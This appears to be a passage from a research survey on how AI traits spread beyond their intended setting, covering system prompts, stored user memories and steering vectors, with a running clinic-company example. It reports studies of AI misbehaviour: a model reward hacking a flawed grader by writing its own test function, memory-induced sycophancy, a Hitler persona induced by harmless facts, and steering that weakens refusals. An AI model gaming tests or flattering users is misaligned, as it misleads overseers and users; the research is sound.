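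Fading, unlike leakage, would leave the clinic company's coding and medicines features unaffected, but the support assistant would gradually sound like the ordinary assistant. Losing a slightly warmer tone may not matter much. It matters more if the prompt also contains a safeguard, such as an instruction to correct wrong doses, because that could fade too.

### When the prompt contradicts training

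A prompt's effect also depends on what the model learned in training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. They then tested it and the original model under two prompts, one with an instruction to refuse harmful requests and the other with an instruction to accept everything. Both prompts required a one-word answer, ACCEPT or REFUSE. The table shows how many harmful requests each model accepted.

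| System prompt | Original model | Model tuned to accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0% | 26.2% |
| Accept everything | 76.1% | 100% |

Instructing the model to refuse prevented most of the trained behaviour, but the model still accepted about one in four harmful requests. The original model's training was similarly persistent. That model refused 24% of harmful requests even when instructed to accept them all. These are one-word answers from a small model, so the exact rates may not hold for full replies or larger models.

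In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a prompt had no visible benefit. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which the model could pass by writing its own test function. The trained model cheated this way on 49.8% of problems under its training prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that told it to solve problems normally and not to cheat.

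It would therefore be safer for the clinic company to leave the shared model alone and ask for warmth only in the support chat's prompt. If it trained the model to be agreeable everywhere and relied on a prompt to make the medicines feature strict, some of the agreeableness would probably remain in that feature.

### Examples can suggest a whole character

A developer can put a few sample exchanges in the prompt for the model to imitate, instead of describing how it should respond. The model may pick up more from them than the developer meant to show. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues described giving Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions and answers based on Adolf Hitler's life. Each fact, such as his birth in Austria near the German border, was harmless and not enough on its own to identify him.

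With about six of these facts in the prompt, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its answers to unrelated questions also changed. A second model rated these answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning roughly how far they were from harmful or extreme. The average rating fell from about 92 to about 53 on five questions chosen to reveal such changes, and from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

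*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers an explanation for the sudden change. It treats examples as evidence about a hidden concept, such as the kind of person who is speaking. Suppose the odds that the speaker is a certain character start at 1 to 1,000, and each example multiplies them by ten. The probability is about 9% after two examples, 50% after three and 91% after four. A developer who tests a prompt with two examples could therefore misjudge the effect of four.

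Berczi and colleagues used tags to restrict the new identity. They tagged the facts about Hitler and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then identified as Hitler almost every time a new question had the tags, and stayed closer to its usual self when it didn't. Tagging the assistant's answers instead reversed the pattern, so the tags were responsible.

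The tags work like a learned condition, except that the model picks up the rule from the prompt and its weights don't change. The model can therefore misapply the rule. If the clinic company wants sample replies to influence only the support chat, leaving them out of the other prompts would work better than including them everywhere with a tag.

The effect varied between models and didn't appear with every set of examples. Qwen3-Next 80B was less susceptible than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the three. GPT-4.1 took on the Hitler identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment rating fell only to between 70 and 80. Examples based on the Terminator films and US presidents also had some effect, but three other datasets, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, produced essentially no change of persona with up to 90 examples. Those three came from an earlier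 study in which fine-tuning on narrow data did change models broadly.

Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples have to point to a coherent character who appears often in the model's original training text. A friendly customer-service agent might qualify, but they didn't test such everyday roles. A cautious developer could include examples in which the agent warmly tells a customer that they are wrong, so that the examples suggest a character who is honest as well as friendly.

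Examples in the prompt can also counteract training, but they become less effective as training continues. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled the prompt with ordinary assistant answers. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five.

### What remains after the prompt is gone

Deleting a system prompt removes p from the formula above, but the conversation h still contains the replies the model wrote under that prompt. If a ChatGPT user switches from Friendly to Efficient halfway through a chat, the new setting applies at once, but the friendly replies stay in the conversation that the model is continuing. Luz de Araujo and colleagues kept the persona prompt in place throughout, so their results don't show how long earlier replies would sustain a trait after the prompt was deleted.

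The way software presents old replies to a model may affect how it behaves. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in a prompt made susceptible models misbehave more broadly when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. Warm replies may not work the same way, but a chat history looks like something to continue. When the support chat hands a case to the medicines feature, the clinic company could pass on a short factual summary instead of the full conversation.

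Users and software can also carry replies into new conversations. ChatGPT users can save a reply as a source for later chats in the same project, and notes in memory can carry a user's preferences beyond that project.

Training is the most lasting way for a prompted disposition to spread beyond its setting. OpenAI may train its models on chats from personal accounts if the user leaves that setting on, but by default it doesn't use chats from business accounts. It also uses information about how people use custom instructions, for example to teach models to follow them "without overdoing it". If a company trains its shared model on replies written under a warm prompt, deleting the prompt may no longer remove the warmth. The clinic company could guard against this by recording which prompt was active in each conversation and leaving the support chats out of its general training data.

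## Do stored memories of a user affect answers where they do not belong?

Stored memories often affect answers where they do not belong. An assistant's memories are short notes about a user that software adds to the user's later prompts. The software can reliably keep one user's memories out of another user's chats, but it often adds a user's own memories whatever the subject, so the model has to pick out the relevant ones. In tests, models frequently used irrelevant memories, and they sided with users' stored opinions even more often. Developers can reduce both problems, but the most thorough remedy so far also made the memories almost useless.

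### From one chat to the next

Suppose a nurse uses the clinic company's support chat to dispute an invoice. She mentions that she has 20 years' experience and finds it stressful when people contradict her. An assistant with memory would reuse this information in four steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation and extracts short statements, such as "User is a nurse with 20 years' experience" and "User finds it stressful to be contradicted". ChatGPT may do this after each message, and Claude at the end of a session.
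2. The software stores the statements under the nurse's account. Some systems also merge them with older ones or remove those that are out of date.
3. When the nurse starts a new chat, the software selects which statements to use. Many products use all of them.
4. The software inserts the selected statements into the prompt, ahead of the nurse's new question.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the resulting prompt as p = [M ∥ q], where M is the user's list of memories, q is the new question, and ∥ stands for joining the two texts.

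Memory therefore works through an external switch that depends on who is asking, so the company has limited the change to one user but not to one subject. When the nurse later asks the medicines feature whether a dose is safe, her prompt still includes the memory about contradiction.

### Two ways to misuse a memory

Pulipaka and colleagues measured two kinds of failure, one of which is cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one area of a user's life inappropriately influences an answer about another. In one test case, a user asks for deep-sea documentaries, and a stored memory mentions that the user nearly drowned and now fears deep water. Models warned the user about the phobia, although the user had only asked for films. A memory from another area isn't leakage if it is relevant, as a dietary restriction is to a question about restaurants.

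Memory-induced sycophancy occurs when a stored belief or attribute of the user leads the model to side with them on a question that calls for a neutral answer. In one case, a user asked what to include in a proposal for an engineering team's daily workflow. The memories described the user as a lead engineer who considers daily stand-up meetings "micromanagement theater". Models endorsed this view and cited the user's expertise, without giving the arguments for such meetings.

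The benchmark has 200 cases for each failure and 100 in which a good answer requires the memories. Without this last group, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every memory. Each case has a question and 4 to 16 memories. A language model wrote the cases and repeatedly varied them to find versions that produced the worst answers. The researchers then tried the most effective leakage and sycophancy cases on other models, and human reviewers discarded unnatural ones.

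Eighteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered each leakage and sycophancy question three times. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. The table shows failure rates for five of the models, first for a single answer and then for at least one failure in three answers. The last column shows how often a model missed helpful memories or used only some of them, based on one answer per case.

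| Model | Leakage (one answer / any of three) | Sycophancy (one answer / any of three) | Helpful memories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% / 4% | 36% / 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 7% / 13% | 69.5% / 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% / 18% | 76% / 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% / 59.5% | 95.5% / 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 76% / 91% | 96% / 100% | 12% |

Across all 18 models, the median failure rates were 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy when at least one bad answer out of three counted as a failure. For single answers, the medians were 28% for leakage and about 87% for sycophancy. These figures do not estimate how often the failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that would provoke them. When a person checked a sample, about a third of the answers that the scoring model had flagged for leakage were acceptable.

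The memories do cause most of the failures, though. Sycophancy failure rates ranged from 59% to 100% across models, and fell to between 6% and 42% when the researchers replaced the memories with ones from other cases. In another test, five models given no memories still failed about 30% of the time. Some of those failures may be coincidences, since the scoring model could see the user's beliefs but the answering model couldn't.

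The benchmark may also count some reasonable answers as sycophantic. In one example, a user is writing a book which claims that astrology determines whether couples are compatible, and asks which signs of conflict a chapter on couples should explain. Pulipaka and colleagues treat an astrological answer as sycophantic, but the user may just want help with the book. The benchmark is therefore probably better for comparing models than for measuring how sycophantic each one is. Its rankings of eight models largely matched those from human raters.

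### Why extracted memories can be worse than the original chat

A stored memory leaves out most of the conversation it came from. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes models more sycophantic. Its benchmark, MIST, released in June 2026, has 398 questions about science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which most people agree. For each, language models wrote a conversation in which a user expresses a plausible misconception that points to the wrong answer. The tested model then answered the question with no context, with the full conversation, or with memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it.

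The researchers defined the sycophancy rate as

P(y = y\* | y₀ = ŷ)

where y is the model's answer with the added context, y\* is the wrong answer that the misconception suggests, y₀ is the model's answer without context and ŷ is the correct answer. The measure therefore covers only questions that the model can answer correctly on its own. If it gets 180 questions right without context, and 45 of those answers switch to the user's wrong answer, the rate is 45 ÷ 180 = 25%. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

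| Context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Other models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full chat to 40.2% with Mem0. A question about a dose is closer to those in the science and medicine column, where memory roughly tripled a low rate. That is much less worrying than the rates for moral dilemmas, but a clinic would still want to avoid the increase.

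Bensal and colleagues varied the text and the prompt separately to find the cause. With the same minimal prompt, the sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas was 12.6% for the full text of the chat and 27.7% for the extracted memories, so extraction was a large part of the problem. The prompt also mattered, because the rate for the full text rose to 21.4% when the prompt presented that text as stored memories.

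Extraction seems to do harm by keeping what the user said and losing the assistant's reply. With Mem0, the rate on moral dilemmas was almost the same whether the assistant in the original chat had supported the misconception (43.7%) or pushed back (42.1%). With Zep, which retains more of the assistant's side, the rate was 24.8% after support and 15.7% after pushback. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. Shortening alone doesn't explain the effect, since summaries of the chats produced less sycophancy than extracted memories at every length tested.

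The researchers tried three changes to Mem0, and used a separate test of long conversations to check whether the model could still recall facts.

| Version | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Accuracy of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides instead of extracted memories | 12.8% | 75.7% |

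Neither of the last two is ready for use in a product, even though both appear to be improvements. Including the assistant's replies often produced memories that attributed both the misconception and its correction to the user. The summaries cannot be updated, so contradictions would build up. A better design would record who said what, for example "User thought this dose was safe; the assistant explained that it is too high."

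### Can a model ignore the wrong memories and still use the right ones?

Even with better extraction, an accurate memory can appear in an answer about an unrelated subject. One remedy is to give the model only the memories that resemble the question. Software converts the question and each memory into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, compares the lists, and drops any memory whose similarity to the question is below a threshold. Pulipaka and colleagues eliminated leakage with a strict threshold, but the models then failed on 97% of the questions that required memories. A helpful memory may not resemble the question much. For example, a peanut allergy matters when a user asks for a birthday cake recipe, even if the request doesn't mention health.

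Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept all the memories but grouped them under headings such as "Health", "Finance" and "Schedule". A language model assigned each memory to one of eleven headings. In the more effective version, it could also add its own headings, such as "Family". That version reduced leakage in all seven models tested, by 8.8 percentage points on average. The version with only the fixed headings reduced it by 5.7 points.

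*MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the observation that even accurate and relevant memories can mislead a model. In a check on 75 such cases, adding the memories reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. The paper's example is a user who is a cardiologist. This justifies explaining a new guideline in technical language, but not recommending the treatment the user prefers when the evidence about the patient supports another.

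The method doesn't change the stored memories, but adds three steps before the user sees an answer. The model first considers different tasks in which each memory might come up, and writes down what the memory could and couldn't justify in each. It then compares these notes with the actual request and writes an instruction for using each memory. For the cardiologist, the instruction might allow the memory to affect vocabulary but not the choice of treatment. Finally, the model writes an answer and checks that each main point has an appropriate source.

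In one case that would worry the clinic company, a user asked how to stop severe bleeding in an injured friend who had no special medical conditions, but the stored memories mentioned haemophilia and blood thinners. Without the method, the model correctly recommended pressing on the wound but wrongly said that the friend had these conditions. With the method, it gave the same advice without mentioning them.

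The table compares the remedies on the PersistBench cases, using the stricter rule that counts one bad answer in three as a failure. The rows come from different sets of models, so changes within a row are more meaningful than differences between rows. The MemAdapter figures are averages over five memory systems, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Remedy | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
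|---|---|---|---|
| Strict similarity threshold | 50% → 0% | 88% → 14% | 20% → 97% |
| Selection by a second language model | 50% → 31% | Almost unchanged | 19% → 27% |
| Grouping with flexible headings | 56% → 47% | 96.5% → about 95% | 23% → 21% |
| MemAdapter | 34% → 30% | 80% → 54% | 3% → 4% |

Grouping slightly improved useful personalisation but hardly affected sycophancy. This makes sense, because headings only help when a memory and a question belong to different subjects. The engineer's dislike of stand-up meetings and the question about the team's workflow both belong under "Employment".

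Flexible grouping may not reduce leakage in every model either. When Ning and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, leakage was 1 to 2.5 points higher with each of the five memory systems. Results for single answers were mixed.

MemAdapter reduced sycophancy much more than grouping did, though the model still failed in over half the cases. Its effect on useful personalisation depended on the memory system. Failures to use helpful memories fell with two systems and rose with three, at worst from 3% to 9%. On another benchmark, MemAdapter lowered GPT-5.6-sol's score for appropriate personalisation by about 4 to 9 points with three of the systems and raised it by 1 to 3 points with the other two. Answers took just under 7 seconds on average, about as long as with the competing remedies.

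A simpler method has the model discard irrelevant memories before it answers. It reduced leakage more than MemAdapter did with four of the five systems, but it lowered sycophancy by no more than 5 points. A developer might therefore choose between the two methods based on whether leakage or sycophancy matters more.

The clinic company could also keep a separate memory for each feature, so that nothing from the support chat reaches the medicines prompt. A general chatbot lacks this option, but the company's software can identify which feature each request comes from. The separation wouldn't depend on the model's judgement, though the nurse would sometimes have to repeat herself, and the medicines feature could still defer to opinions she had expressed while using it.

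### When a memory records a user's mood

Some memories describe how a user feels. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested whether this information makes models less willing to criticise. They used 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly, and 400 posts that stated unpopular opinions. Seven models responded to each post twice, once when it was presented as an unnamed narrator's account and once when it was presented as a message from the user.

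In one post, the narrator is a juror who recognises the defendant as someone who was unpleasant to people at college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. When asked to evaluate the narrator, the model called this highly unethical. It was less critical when the same post came from the user, and less critical still when the system prompt added that the user had been feeling sad.

Even without any information about the user's mood, the models withheld between 28% and 46% of their criticisms when they replied to the user directly. Some of this gap may come from the wording, since only the narrator version explicitly asked for an evaluation. The effect of mood is easier to interpret, because the user's message was identical with and without the added sentence. Describing the user as lonely increased the share of withheld criticisms by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared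 with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Since even joy had an effect, some of the increase may come from adding any personal detail.

On the opinion posts, users' negative moods mostly made models avoid taking a position rather than agree. When the system prompt described the user as angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into non-committal replies rose by 63.2 points. A test that only counted agreement would miss this. If the nurse asks about a dangerous dose, a sympathetic reply that doesn't answer the question is little better than a wrong answer.

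The source of the information mattered for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed relatively little when the system prompt described the user's mood, but the share of its criticisms that it withheld rose 16 points when users had mentioned their distress earlier in the conversation. The clinic company would need to test both cases. In the warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, sadness affected accuracy when it appeared in the user's message. With a stored memory, the model could take last week's sadness into account even when the user's question doesn't mention it.

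### What deleting a memory undoes

A deleted memory should have no direct effect on later conversations, much like an instruction removed from a system prompt. The nearest evidence is from Pulipaka and colleagues, who found that sycophancy fell sharply when they withheld all memories. However, none of these researchers deleted a stored memory and then retested the assistant, so the limits of deletion have to be inferred from how the systems work.

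Deleting a memory may not remove the information in it, because other entries may contain the same information. Of the systems that Ning and colleagues tested, MemoryBank also keeps summaries of past events and of the user's personality, and A-MEM can revise existing memories when a new one arrives. If a personality summary already describes the nurse as sensitive to contradiction, deleting the original memory may not change the summary. The software could also extract the memory again if it reprocesses the old chat. Replies that the model has already written remain, as they do when a prompt is deleted.

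Users can also correct a memory instead of deleting it. In Bensal and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy fell steeply when users accepted a correction, but they accepted it before the system had extracted any memories. If a correction comes later, the old and new versions may both remain in storage. Ning and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol on cases in which a user's preference had changed, and it followed the current preference only 53% to 86% of the time, depending on the memory system. MemAdapter raised this to between 91% and 94%. For anything that could affect a dose, the clinic company should therefore delete the old memory and rebuild any summary based on it, instead of keeping the old memory alongside the correction.

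## Can steering vectors switch a trait on for some requests only?

Steering vectors can change a trait for some requests only, as long as software can identify those requests. All other requests run exactly as they would without steering. Developers can also turn the vector on based on a request's topic, but such triggers sometimes activate for the wrong requests or miss some they should catch. When the vector is on, it often changes the trait less than a prompt would, and it can affect how readily the model refuses harmful requests.

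### How to make a steering vector

A steering vector for agreeableness compares the model's activations at one layer over two sets of answers:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

While the model writes a reply, the software replaces each activation h at that layer with

h + αv

where α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the trait, a negative one weakens it, and an α of zero changes nothing.

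Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the agreeable answers average (4, 1) and the others average (1, 2), then v = (3, −1). Suppose the activation at some point in a reply is (2, 3). With α = 0.5 it becomes (3.5, 2.5), which is closer to the agreeable average. With α = 3 it becomes (11, 0), which is far from anything in either set, and the model may start writing nonsense.

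Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the process in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and several later studies use their method. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, describe its steps in detail:

1. A strong language model writes five instructions that bring out the trait, five that suppress it, and 40 questions whose answers might show it.
2. The target model answers 20 of the questions ten times under each instruction. This gives 1,000 answers written under instructions to show the trait and 1,000 written under instructions to suppress it.
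3. A judge model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence. The software discards incoherent answers and any that didn't follow the instruction.
4. The software computes the vector from the remaining answers. Researchers use the other 20 questions to test it.

The choice of layer can greatly change how strongly a vector works. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method to make ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, their vector for carelessness produced a trait score of 84 out of 100 at layer 20, but only 16 at layer 15 and 18 at layer 25. The table shows how four of the vectors changed the model's scores at different strengths.

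| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate (high agreeableness) | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested (low agreeableness) | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |

The model was already so compassionate that the vector could add only about six points. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* calls such a trait "natural", meaning that it scores at least 70 without steering and rises by no more than 10 with it. If the clinic's customers find the assistant curt, a vector for an outgoing manner would probably make more difference than one for compassion.

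The outgoing vector might also add a trait the company doesn't want. It pointed in a fairly similar direction to the careless vector, with a cosine of 0.635. Feng and colleagues didn't report whether the outgoing vector made answers more careless, but in a similar pair they tested, the nervousness vector raised the nervousness score by 84 points and the carelessness score by 15. The compassionate vector had less effect on another trait in the one test of this kind. When they varied its strength while holding the outgoing vector constant, the extraversion score changed by no more than 1.2 points. None of their ten vectors was for sycophancy, the side effect the clinic company would most want to know about.

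### Choosing which requests get the vector

With an external switch, the clinic company can set α to 1 in the support chat and 0 everywhere else, which is as dependable as choosing a system prompt by feature. If the company sets α to 0 during a conversation, the next reply is unsteered, but earlier steered replies remain in the conversation. The main practical obstacle is that the software has to read and change the model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model usually can't do. Researchers test steering on open models for the same reason.

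A general chatbot has no feature name to go by. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST that decides from the model's activations instead. It uses a second vector, c, which represents a type of request. The software computes

h + f · αv

where f is 1 if the activation matches the condition and 0 if it doesn't. To measure the match, the software takes the part of h that lies along c and calculates its cosine with h. If h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the part along c is (3, 0) and the cosine is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would add the steering vector. An automatic search chooses the threshold, the layer, and whether a match means a value above or below the threshold.

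Lee and colleagues made a condition vector from 4,050 harmful requests and 4,050 ordinary ones, and paired it with a steering vector for refusal. They tested the pair on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows refusal rates before and after steering.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
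| OLMo | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

False triggers therefore raised the rate of wrong refusals by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. That is impressive for a method that requires no training, but the harmless test requests came from the same collection as those used to set the condition, so the rate could be higher for requests the developers didn't anticipate.

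Triggers can also fail to activate the steering vector. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic language and found that in Gemma 2 2B the condition was often not met, so toxicity fell only a little however strong the vector was. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, CAST damaged general knowledge and fluency. It worked better in a 7-billion-parameter model, perhaps because a larger model's activations contain more information about the request. The paper's method, DSAS, replaces the on-off decision with a small classifier that estimates how strongly the unwanted behaviour is present, and scales the vector to match.

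In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) also chose which numbers in an activation to change. Their software changes only numbers that reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic text, and at each step of a reply it skips any whose current value is already more typical of non-toxic text. In Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with both methods, under the same limit on lost capability.

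These later studies measure how much ability a model loses for a given change in behaviour, and don't report a false-trigger rate that can be compared with Lee and colleagues' figure. They also concern toxicity and unwanted topics. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) notes that researchers have often studied conditional steering only for refusal. How well it would work for agreeableness is largely unknown.

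Lee and colleagues tried to make models answer only one category of request and refuse all others. This worked better for hate speech, whose meaning was further from the other categories, than for legal questions. Invoices and medicine doses are fairly distinct subjects, so a condition vector could probably tell most requests about them apart. A message that disputes an invoice and then asks about a dose would be harder, because CAST decides once whether to steer and applies that decision to the whole reply.

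Feng and colleagues had the model set the steering strength for each reply. Before replying, the model reads the user's message and a description of its role, and gives each Big Five trait a number from −2 to 2. The software ignores numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, combines the vectors for the remaining traits and adds the result. On general knowledge questions, the model set values near zero, and its accuracy hardly changed. This step added about 0.6 seconds to replies that took 11 seconds.

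In simulated conversations where a character had to react to events, a judge model preferred the steered replies 73% to 91% of the time, but rated their information better only about half the time (48% to 61%). The method also relies on the model to detect when warmth is inappropriate. If an upset nurse has a dose wrong, the model might well select more compassion.

### Vectors can weaken on real tasks

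Researchers usually make a vector from short general questions, such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?", and often test it on similar ones. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) checked whether vectors still worked on more realistic tasks. They made 36 writing-style vectors for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tuned each vector's layer and strength to make the style as strong as possible while keeping the text coherent.

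Even on the original kind of question, some vectors had little effect or made the text incoherent. The most reliable ones produced traits that affect the whole answer and are already common in chatbot writing, such as bullet points, a step-by-step structure, or a formal or informal tone. Rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet were among the hardest to produce. Some results depended on the model. For example, the emoji vector worked well in Qwen but not in Llama.

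Subbiah and colleagues then had the steered models summarise documents and write emails. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries, and a few became stronger. The tweet style, which had barely worked on general questions, became much stronger in both models. A vector may therefore capture how a trait appears in one kind of text rather than the trait in general. Summaries are also usually impersonal, which may make an unusual style harder to add.

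Agreeableness is a disposition, not a writing style, so it might transfer better or worse than a writing style would. The nearest comparison is probably the formal and informal tones, which were among the styles that worked best on general questions. Still, the clinic company would do well to make its vector from support conversations and tune the strength on them too. It could then check a sample of real replies before relying on the score from the general questions.

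### Combining a warm vector with a sceptical one

Making a model warmer can also make it more sycophantic, so the company might want to add a vector that counteracts sycophancy. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering with such vectors reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested. Models that were initially more sycophantic usually improved more, but even the three best results levelled off at around 25%.

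*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors for characters such as a sceptic and a judge, which Lu and colleagues had released with their study of the default persona. The vectors for doubting characters reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a vector made specifically for that purpose, and the models stayed accurate when the user was right. Since the two kinds of vector pointed in largely unrelated directions, there seems to be more than one way to make a model less sycophantic. But the method doesn't always work. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction for giving in to user pushback in either model.

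Steering with several vectors is harder than steering with one. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two at once, the average trait score was 16 to 40 points lower than with each alone, depending on the model and how they combined the vectors. Some combinations kept both traits fairly strong but produced incoherent text. Scaling every vector to the same length and averaging them kept the text much more coherent, but one trait tended to dominate. With four vectors on the summary and email tasks, most methods left the traits absent or reversed.

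Feng and colleagues had much better results with a pair of vectors for inventiveness and nervousness. When they used both vectors together, the scores were 87.9 for inventiveness and 44.8 for nervousness, compared with 88.4 and 45.6 when they used each alone. The small side effect on carelessness was the sum of the two vectors' separate side effects. The results were probably better because Feng and colleagues picked two nearly unrelated directions and gave both a moderate strength of 1, whereas Subbiah and colleagues combined many styles after tuning each one to be as strong as possible on its own.

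This suggests that the clinic company could test a warm vector and a sceptical one together at low strengths. Two vectors that work well separately may partly cancel each other, since some of what makes a reply warm may also make it less sceptical.

### Is steering better than a prompt?

Heyman and Vandeputte compared standard persona vectors with system prompts for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A stronger vector produces more of the trait but less coherent text, so they adjusted the strength until the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. They then compared how strongly the replies showed the traits, on a scale from 0 to 100.

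| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard persona vector | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| System prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Trained vectors at every layer, with varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The standard vector did much worse than the prompt. To find out why, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes the model's activations. The change was large at some points in a reply and almost zero at others, whereas a standard vector makes the same change at every point. A strength high enough to affect the words that matter may be too high for all the others.

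The last row of the table shows their alternative, which imitates the prompt. Training gives each layer its own vector and a simple rule for setting the strength at each point:

strength = max(0, w · h + b)

Here h is the current activation, and w and b are numbers learned in training. If w · h + b is negative, the software adds nothing. This method matched or beat the prompt in all three models, but trained vectors with a constant strength did nearly as well when applied at every layer, scoring 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6. Varying the strength made more difference when the software steered only one layer. The method also needs training for every trait, which makes steering less convenient.

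Feng and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion about simple vectors. On a personality test with a maximum score of 10, their vectors averaged 9.60 across the Big Five traits, compared with 8.39 for a one-adjective prompt. But steering brought no gain on agreeableness, the trait that matters here, where the vector scored 9.69 and the prompt 9.72. Feng and colleagues also didn't adjust the methods to produce equally coherent text, so their comparison with prompts is less strict than Heyman and Vandeputte's.

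A prompt is therefore the better starting point for making a support chat more agreeable. Steering may be worth the extra work in long conversations, where prompted traits tend to fade. Activation capping, a related method, kept a trait steady in the small test in *Persona Cartography*. Prompting and steering also work together. When Heyman and Vandeputte added steering to prompts that asked for a particular format, models generally followed the instructions more often, though their text sometimes became less coherent.

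### Side effects on accuracy and refusals

Steering can make a model worse at reasoning and at finding information in a long text. Luo and colleagues trace part of this problem to attention, the process that sets how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. The model gives each piece a score, and the differences between scores determine each piece's share of the attention. For example, two pieces with equal scores get half the attention each. This doesn't change if steering raises both scores by 1, but if it raises only one of them by 1, that piece gets 73% of the attention and the other gets 27%.

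In texts of about 250 pieces, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Steering tended to move attention away from these important pieces, which might include the number of milligrams in a question about medicines. Preventing all changes in attention also removed most of the intended effect, so Luo and colleagues removed only the parts of the vector that moved attention from important pieces to unimportant ones. This made the loss of ability five to seven times smaller and kept over 95% of the steering effect. They studied vectors added inside the attention mechanism, so their explanation may not fully apply to persona vectors, which are usually added elsewhere.

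Steering vectors can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests, even when the trait seems unrelated to safety. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 25.3% of the harmful requests that Feng and colleagues gave it. The vectors for inventiveness and carelessness raised this to 29.8% and 29.1%, while those for nervousness and a preference for routine lowered it to 21.1% and 20.5%. The vectors for being compassionate and outgoing changed it by only about one point, to 24.1% and 26.5%, which could easily be due to chance.

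*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering for every behaviour it examined made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. A learned correction to the vectors removed much of this increase while mostly preserving the intended effect. The corrected vectors also had about the same effect on general knowledge, maths and instruction following as the originals. A vector can apparently contain a component that weakens refusals and isn't needed for the trait.

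With an external switch, these side effects at least stay within the support chat.

### Preventative steering

A developer can also use a vector during fine-tuning to keep an unwanted trait out of the model's weights. In this method, called preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards.

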